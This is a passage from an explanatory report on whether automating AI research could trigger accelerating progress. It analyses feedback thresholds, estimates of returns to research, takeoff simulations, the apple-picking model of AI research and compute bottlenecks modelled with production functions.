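Because the elasticities in a loop multiply, lowering any one of them weakens the whole loop. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency in the accelerating case raised AI's contribution to research by only 0.8 per cent, the core loop would fall from 0.6 to 0.48 and the total from 1.1 to 0.98, so growth would fade. A shortage of data, human judgement or computing power for experiments can lower an elasticity in this way.

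Progress can still be fast when the total is below 1, because people can speed it up by adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts current AI below that threshold, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar threshold from a reproduction number, a term better known from epidemiology. He takes the boost that a gain in AI capability could give to later research, multiplies it by the share that survives testing, review and training, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. In the simple case where AI does all the research and none of the boost is lost, his reproduction number is λ/β, the same as r.

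Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop has passed the threshold. More money or computing power can speed up research without changing Burtsev's ratio, and a system just above the threshold may look much like one just below it. The threshold doesn't have to coincide with digital AGI or any other level of ability. It depends on how much AI helps research and how hard research has become, so a laboratory could cross it while people still do part of the work, or automate all of the work and still not cross it.

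The delay limits the speed of amplification. In Burtsev's equations, the effect of a small extra improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, the effect can at most roughly double in a year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Underlying progress could be much faster, since the limit applies only to the amplification.

Laboratories also learn from one another. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even when each would be below it on its own, because an advance at one laboratory may give another better tools, and some of the gains return to the first. This makes it risky to judge the whole industry from measurements inside one laboratory.

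### Growth spurts

A total above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will probably cause temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. A second tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, which raises efficiency by about another 9 per cent. However much AI improves its half, overall efficiency can never more than double. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in that half raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After the first tenfold improvement, it adds about 0.09 per cent, and after the second, about 0.01 per cent. The feedback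 loop therefore weakens, and the speed-up ends unless AI starts to improve the other process as well.

A spurt can also end because the component is close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where a result takes little time and computing power to check. An AI system can quickly test whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but testing whether a new network design is better may take an expensive training run. They would like researchers to record which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI assistance, to help distinguish a brief speed-up from one that can last.

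Algorithms could also improve faster and faster while most useful abilities did not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the total must stay above 1 after adjusting for any change in how strongly efficiency affects broad capabilities. If the loops add up to 1.1, but that effect weakens by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the adjusted total is 0.9, so algorithmic progress would accelerate while growth in broad capabilities slowed.

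Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing power, present methods might not produce a system that excels at work that algorithms can't score. An explosion in algorithmic efficiency might therefore produce a system that is superb at optimising AI training, but it might lead to superintelligence only if those skills carried over to other fields.

### Loops through chips and factories

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but AI could help design and make chips too. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other methods that don't depend on new hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw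 materials.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

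These are Forethought's very rough estimates, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots roughly doubles the rate of production, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. There is no such guarantee for new software ideas. But a loop with a long delay can accelerate for years before anything dramatic happens.

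Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then chip production, which is also their order from shortest delay to longest. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies already have access to their own researchers' work. Chip designers often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves less data for AI to learn from, and their experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also requires advanced robots.

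The loops can reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. An economic loop adds to this, because higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

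With several sectors, simply adding up the loops no longer works, because efficiency and chips, for example, accumulate separately. One instead puts the strengths of all the links into a table and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of the whole system. The threshold is still 1. Suppose a software sector has internal feedback of 0.8 and a chip sector has 0.7, so that neither would accelerate alone. Suppose also that the link from software to chips has a strength of 0.4 and the link from chips to software 0.3. For two sectors like these, Cunningham and colleagues give a simple test, which is whether the product of the two shortfalls is smaller than the product of the two links:

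(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

It is smaller, so the combined system accelerates, with a dominant eigenvalue of 1.1, the same as the total in the accelerating software case. Progress can therefore still accelerate when r is below 1 for software alone, once AI also improves chips.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is. Within six years, growth in the simulation reaches a mathematical singularity, the point at which it becomes infinite. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

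The six-year figure is more useful as evidence that modest automation outside software could matter than as a forecast. Ord's result gives a reason to discount the singularity itself, since factories take time to build and no company can add infinitely many generations of chips in six years. The simulation also starts with fully automated software research and assumes that trends continue well beyond the observed range.

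The economic loop could begin inside a single company, long before AI had much effect on the wider economy. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help train a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening. In principle, progress could accelerate this way even if algorithms didn't improve, if each gain in capability brought in enough money to pay for a larger one.

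Forethought considers several scenarios for the loops fairly plausible. In one, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress without automated factories, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In another, software drives rapid progress that slows after a gain of about three orders of magnitude, and the chip loops bring further acceleration later. Forethought counts a gain of that size as roughly one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If one such jump were enough to get from digital AGI to superintelligence, the transition could be over before the chip loops had made much difference.

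## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that a steady research effort doesn't produce steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise this as stable growth requiring an ever-increasing quantity of research.

That doesn't rule out a quick takeoff. It means that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether r, the return to research, is above 1. Semiconductors illustrate the difference. Because the productivity of chip research fell about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, keeping up the pace took a little over four doublings of effort. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled more than 21 times over the same period:

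21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5

Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of chip capacity. The chip industry is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its r is far above 1. But better chips, like new drugs, didn't provide more researchers, so chip progress never became self-accelerating.

### Estimating r from human research

Nobody can yet measure r for a laboratory staffed entirely by AI, so researchers estimate it from human research. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6.

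Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made a statistical version of this calculation in 2024 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They used the number of researchers in a field as their measure of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson report the central estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

| Field | Estimate of r |
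|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. Estimates of r for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best data don't settle whether r is above 1. A head count also misses changes in the quality of researchers. And the computer vision figure concerns the cost of training a model, while the size of an artificial workforce depends on the cost of running one.

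Eth and Davidson therefore adjust the estimates. They think r could be up to twice as high because better training combines with other improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model. New abilities that don't show up as lower costs could plausibly double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4 for present-day AI research. But human researchers made their discoveries while their stock of chips was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock.

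In the later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden reach their central estimate of 1.2 by a similar series of corrections:

| Correction | Reason | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
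| × 9/16 | Researchers can't look for easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate of r is 1.2, and the corrections used to reach it are larger than its distance from 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate. For example, one correction doubles r to account for more capable models, but small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If every other step is unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 gives about 1.6. An r of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable guess, but only weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

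### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of r also depend on how quickly algorithms are improving, and researchers disagree about that by a factor of three or more. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 every year, counting only improvements in pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text. For all methods together, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5, and Ho (2026) estimated a factor of 10.

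The NanoGPT speedrun provides a more direct measurement. In this public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year.

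These estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho's tenfold figure includes fine-tuning and other work after pre-training, which has become much more important since 2024. The NanoGPT contestants optimised one small model for one target and got a new result every few minutes. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* notes that new algorithms tend to bring larger gains in larger models, so model size also affects the estimates.

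Measurement error is another cause. Outside contests like NanoGPT, researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it by subtracting what extra training compute would explain from the improvement in AI capabilities. Few laboratories have published their training compute since 2024, and underestimating it makes algorithms look better than they are. Even the threefold estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the time efficiency takes to double is 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold gain a year.

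The choice has a large effect on r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year, counting staff and computing power together. On that assumption, the estimates give:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 6.5-fold | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is the return to research labour alone when the chips for experiments stay fixed, so it isn't directly comparable with these values. Faster progress could also come from faster growth in research effort, without a higher r. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year because research effort has started to grow fivefold a year, r is about 1.4. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than it was.

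### Simulating a takeoff driven by software

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after AI had taken over all of AI research. In their scenario, each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AI systems that think at 30 times human speed, and the stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation repeatedly draws random values for three main parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
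|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour. In a simple economic model, Davidson and Houlden give labour and experimental compute equal weight, so thinking 30 times faster multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Together, these give a 15-fold speed-up. A survey of five AI researchers implied 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

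After that, progress depends on r, which in the simulation falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of those doublings, or a little under two orders of magnitude of improvement in the median case, and progress then slows.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement by comparing AI with the brain. They assume that training the first AI to automate AI research takes about 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. AI would then have to improve by roughly four orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do. They guess that better data, learning algorithms and coordination could add another four to ten orders of magnitude, since the brain has to fit in a skull and can process only so much in a lifetime.

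Davidson and Houlden measure progress in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of growing compute. They find about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the chances are about 40 and 10 per cent. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster than now and could be more than ten times faster, but would not be thirty times faster without a major new paradigm.

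Much of this comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone makes overall AI progress four times faster. At that pace, AI would make more than three years' worth of progress at the recent rate within a year, even if the pace never increased. With only a twofold speed-up in software, AI would at first improve no faster than it does today.

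Davidson and Houlden agree that their inputs are guesses. They call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. They defend only the broad conclusion, which also held when they allowed for the time needed to retrain models and when they let AI take over research gradually. The gradual version raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about 18 to 32 per cent, but it starts from less advanced software, so they also gave it a higher r and more room for improvement.

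That defence works better for the threefold claim than for the other two. The simulation could not have produced thirty years of progress, because each order of magnitude counts as one year and no run has more than 16 of them. The roughly 58 per cent chance that progress initially accelerates is just the share of the chosen range for r that lies above 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven takeoff would last beyond a single order of magnitude. If they are right, ten years of progress could not happen in one year. Davidson and Houlden themselves note that the largest measured gain in training efficiency they know of, for a model at the level of GPT-2, was about two orders of magnitude.

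### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In their calculation, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from efficiency > 1

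They set the return to research at 1, because they assume that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort triple every year. The ECI gain comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit on a natural-logarithm scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. That leaves the research gain per point, which has to be greater than:

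1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

So acceleration requires each additional ECI point to make research about 15 per cent more productive. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the next model scores about 7 points higher. At 15 per cent per point, those 7 points make research about 2.7 times as productive. With an r of 1, that nearly triples efficiency again, so the feedback loop roughly sustains itself. At 9 per cent per point, research becomes only 1.8 times as productive, and each round brings a smaller efficiency gain than the one before.

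Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made software engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

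Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. But fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change in assumption | Needed per point | Actual per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 6.5-fold a year | 9% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 23% | 9% |
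| AI has only doubled productivity | 15% | 4% |
| The first 8 points raised productivity by 20%, and the last 8 brought it to fourfold | 15% | 15% for the last 8 points |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people do their own work, and research output rises by less than that because it also depends on computing power. Both of these make it less likely that the loop has reached the threshold. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and a takeoff depends on how much the next point will add.

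Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, later described the calibration in a note for METR as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is still useful because it shows what laboratories would have to measure, above all how much each new model speeds up research as a whole.

### Picking the low apples

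Calculations based on r usually assume that AI labour has the same returns as human labour. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that today's AI doesn't work like that. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach any apple with enough effort, while a robot picks cheaply but reaches only the low branches. If s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

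apples left = s · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s) · e^(−px)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on AI, and p and q are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on AI appears only in the first term, so no amount of it helps find apples on the high branches.

Suppose AI can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds those within its reach five times as fast as people do. If a laboratory uses only people or only AI, the shares left on the tree are:

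| Units of spending | People only | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 75% |
| 0.44 | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% |

AI starts out ahead of people at finding improvements, but people catch up and AI then stalls. Running a second copy of the same AI hardly helps, because the first has already found the improvements the second could find. A laboratory should therefore spend on AI first and go back to people once the easy improvements run out. People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before, so each new AI model brings a one-off jump instead of a lasting acceleration.

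Actual progress would look smoother than this. New AI systems arrive every few months, each human discovery may open up easy improvements for AI, and AI also helps people with their own work. The model leaves out the last two effects and the computing power that experiments need.

In October 2024, human contestants in the NanoGPT contest introduced a new training method called Muon, which cut training time by 21 per cent and was later adopted by developers of much larger models. AI systems contributed two improvements, using faster library calls and merging two operations on the chip, which cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent spend about two days improving the training of a similar small model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, for a combined gain of about 11 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that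 agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in about a week, though elsewhere in the paper they say a month.

METR (2026) introduced the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of spending at which human experts catch up with an AI agent and achieve the same improvement. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT contest, where interviews with contributors suggested that a 1 per cent speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements for less than that, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

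Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that spending more on running today's AI agents as researchers does little to speed up progress. The result is good evidence that the agents stalled on this problem, but each agent's curve came from a single run, and the contest is a small problem that people had already worked on for two years. The Decoder also points out that the most capable models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, and in the apple-picking model a stronger AI can reach fruit that its predecessor could not.

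The stall mainly applies to progress before digital AGI. Digital AGI could by definition find nearly any improvement that capable people can, so s would be close to 1 and there would be almost no apples left that only people can reach. The speed of a takeoff would then depend on how many improvements lie just beyond human reach. Cunningham and Shetty consider a version of the model where each harvest makes the next robot taller. They find that progress sustains itself only if the apples beyond human reach are dense enough for each gain in height to bring a larger one. We can't estimate this density from records of human research, because people have never reached those apples.

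## Could a shortage of computing power slow the transition?

A change to a training method may look excellent on paper but make the model worse, so AI laboratories test it by training models with and without the change and comparing them. A million artificial researchers could think of far more changes than a fixed stock of chips could test, and they would need some of those chips to run on.

Experiments also take time. If a new model takes three months to train, a researcher that thinks 30 times as fast as a person waits the equivalent of seven and a half years for the result. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra researchers can't shorten that sequence.

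The experiments may also have to get bigger, because some methods that help a small model don't help a large one. If laboratories have to test ideas on models close in size to their best one, each experiment will need more computing power as their best models grow.

### How laboratories use their research compute

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they went public in January 2026.

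| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to make assumptions about chip prices and how fully each training run used its chips. They are also shares of spending, and experiments probably get fewer calculations per dollar than final training runs, since chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job.

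A laboratory that suddenly had a million artificial researchers would free few chips for them by cancelling its final training runs. At OpenAI, doing so would have raised the budget for everything else by about a tenth. The company could have paid for at most about nine experiments as expensive as all its final runs together, or 9,000 that each cost a thousandth as much. A million researchers would then have had one experiment for every 110 or so of them. A laboratory could also take chips from its customers, but it would lose the revenue.

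### A ceiling on the speed of research

A shortage of experiments matters less if thinking can replace them. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the hopeless ones early. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace it. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), is 1 ÷ (1−ρ). Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, in which case labour alone can keep raising the pace. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one limits how much the other can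 raise the pace.

Suppose K stays at 1 and ρ is negative. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one. The labour term disappears and leaves a ceiling:

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of researchers could make software progress 32 times faster and no more. With ρ = −1, they could only double it. The table gives the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, with α at 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips:

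| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ for labour and capital is about 0.7 and ρ is therefore about −0.4. It argued that if AI research were similar, a software-driven takeoff would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

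Davidson and Houlden's simulation, by contrast, set ρ at zero. With that value, and an allowance for duplicated work, a 900-fold increase in labour gave a 15-fold speed-up. With the same allowance, the speed-up falls to about 7.5 if ρ is −0.2, and to 4.3 if it is −0.4. Their median speed-up of 8 is therefore roughly what a mild compute bottleneck would allow at first. But the simulation doesn't include the ceiling such a bottleneck would impose later.

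### What the companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

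Their method relies on prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee:

ln(compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

On this measure σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute, companies use about 28 per cent more compute per employee.

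Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. That number depends on research compute divided by training compute, so it falls if training compute grows faster than research compute. With this change, the estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

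The results differ because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Over the period, companies spent a rising share of their money on compute. If they wanted calculations, which had become cheaper, this is what one would expect if compute can replace staff. But if they wanted large experiments, they were spending more despite the higher price, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

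Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that their estimate for such experiments could be badly wrong. By contrast, Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI imply that research other than final training cost about nine times as much as the final runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, because the method uses only changes, but the ratio may well have changed over ten years.

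The finding that raw compute and labour are substitutes is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, which would make the two complements.

In this model, if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is above 1, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating whenever r, the return to research, exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find, and in that case even a human staff of constant size could produce such acceleration. But a quick transition doesn't require endless acceleration, so the height of any ceiling on the pace of progress matters more than whether one exists. If labour and compute have equal weight, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times the current pace, and a transition could be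 over long before progress came near that.

### Why the ceiling might be high

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but automated research could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the function over such a range.

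Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. Davidson borrows an explanation from Charles Jones, the economist who developed the growth equation used earlier. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't make much use of them until its managers reorganise production. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

The manufacturing estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than average. That already exceeds the 5.7-fold ceiling in the table for ρ = −0.4.

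His most important argument is that research needs chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In an earlier Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Davidson made the related point that past improvements in algorithms made experiments and training runs more efficient too.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those, because laboratories use the gains to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total stock of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. It doesn't show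 that they could keep doing so without growth in compute, because their supply of chips also grew rapidly throughout those ten years.

The history of AI research gives another reason to doubt a very negative ρ. The production function is symmetrical, so if ρ were very negative, a fixed number of researchers with more and more chips would also hit a ceiling. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, and progress hasn't stopped for lack of people. But this argument, too, is stronger for raw compute than for near-frontier experiments, which haven't become more plentiful.

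Davidson also thinks the ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that adding trillions of superintelligent researchers to today's laboratories would make algorithms improve less than ten times faster. The researchers could design better experiments and optimise every piece of software, and some could work on improvements that need hardly any experiments. He accepts that a sceptic could simply insist on a lower ceiling, and there is no data on what trillions of superintelligent researchers would do.

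He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. He thinks the exact value of ρ within its likely range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table suggests that it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, software progresses 32 times faster if ρ is 0, so a decade of progress would take about four months. If ρ is −0.2, software progresses 10 times faster, and the same progress would take a year.

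### Experiments on research itself

Past data may never settle the matter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at about 0.95 for OpenAI, from the growth of its staff and computing power after late 2022, and attributed about two-thirds of its research effort to compute. If ρ is zero and the stock of chips stops growing, only the remaining third can respond to extra labour, so r falls to about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter for the same reason, from 4 to 3. A cut of two-thirds would have reduced it to 1.3. After their remaining corrections, which multiply r by 9/16 and subtract 0.5, their central estimate would have been about 0.3 instead of 1.2. The size of this correction rests on guesswork, yet it determines whether their estimate implies that progress accelerates or fades.

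Ho and Whitfill therefore want laboratories to run experiments on research. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But testing methods at frontier scale takes an amount of compute that few organisations have.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such a trial cheaper by using AI agents in place of human researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not much of a bottleneck. None of these tests would cover a thousandfold increase in labour, but they would at least replace figures from manufacturing with figures from AI research.

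### Improvements that need scale

Compute also affects how much a discovery helps. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the sources of past gains in algorithmic efficiency in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations from a small Transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

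They then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a fairly easy performance target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives early Transformers about a 350-fold advantage.

A change in how developers allocate compute had a similar but much smaller effect. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this approach saves more compute as compute budgets grow, and that by 2023 it reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

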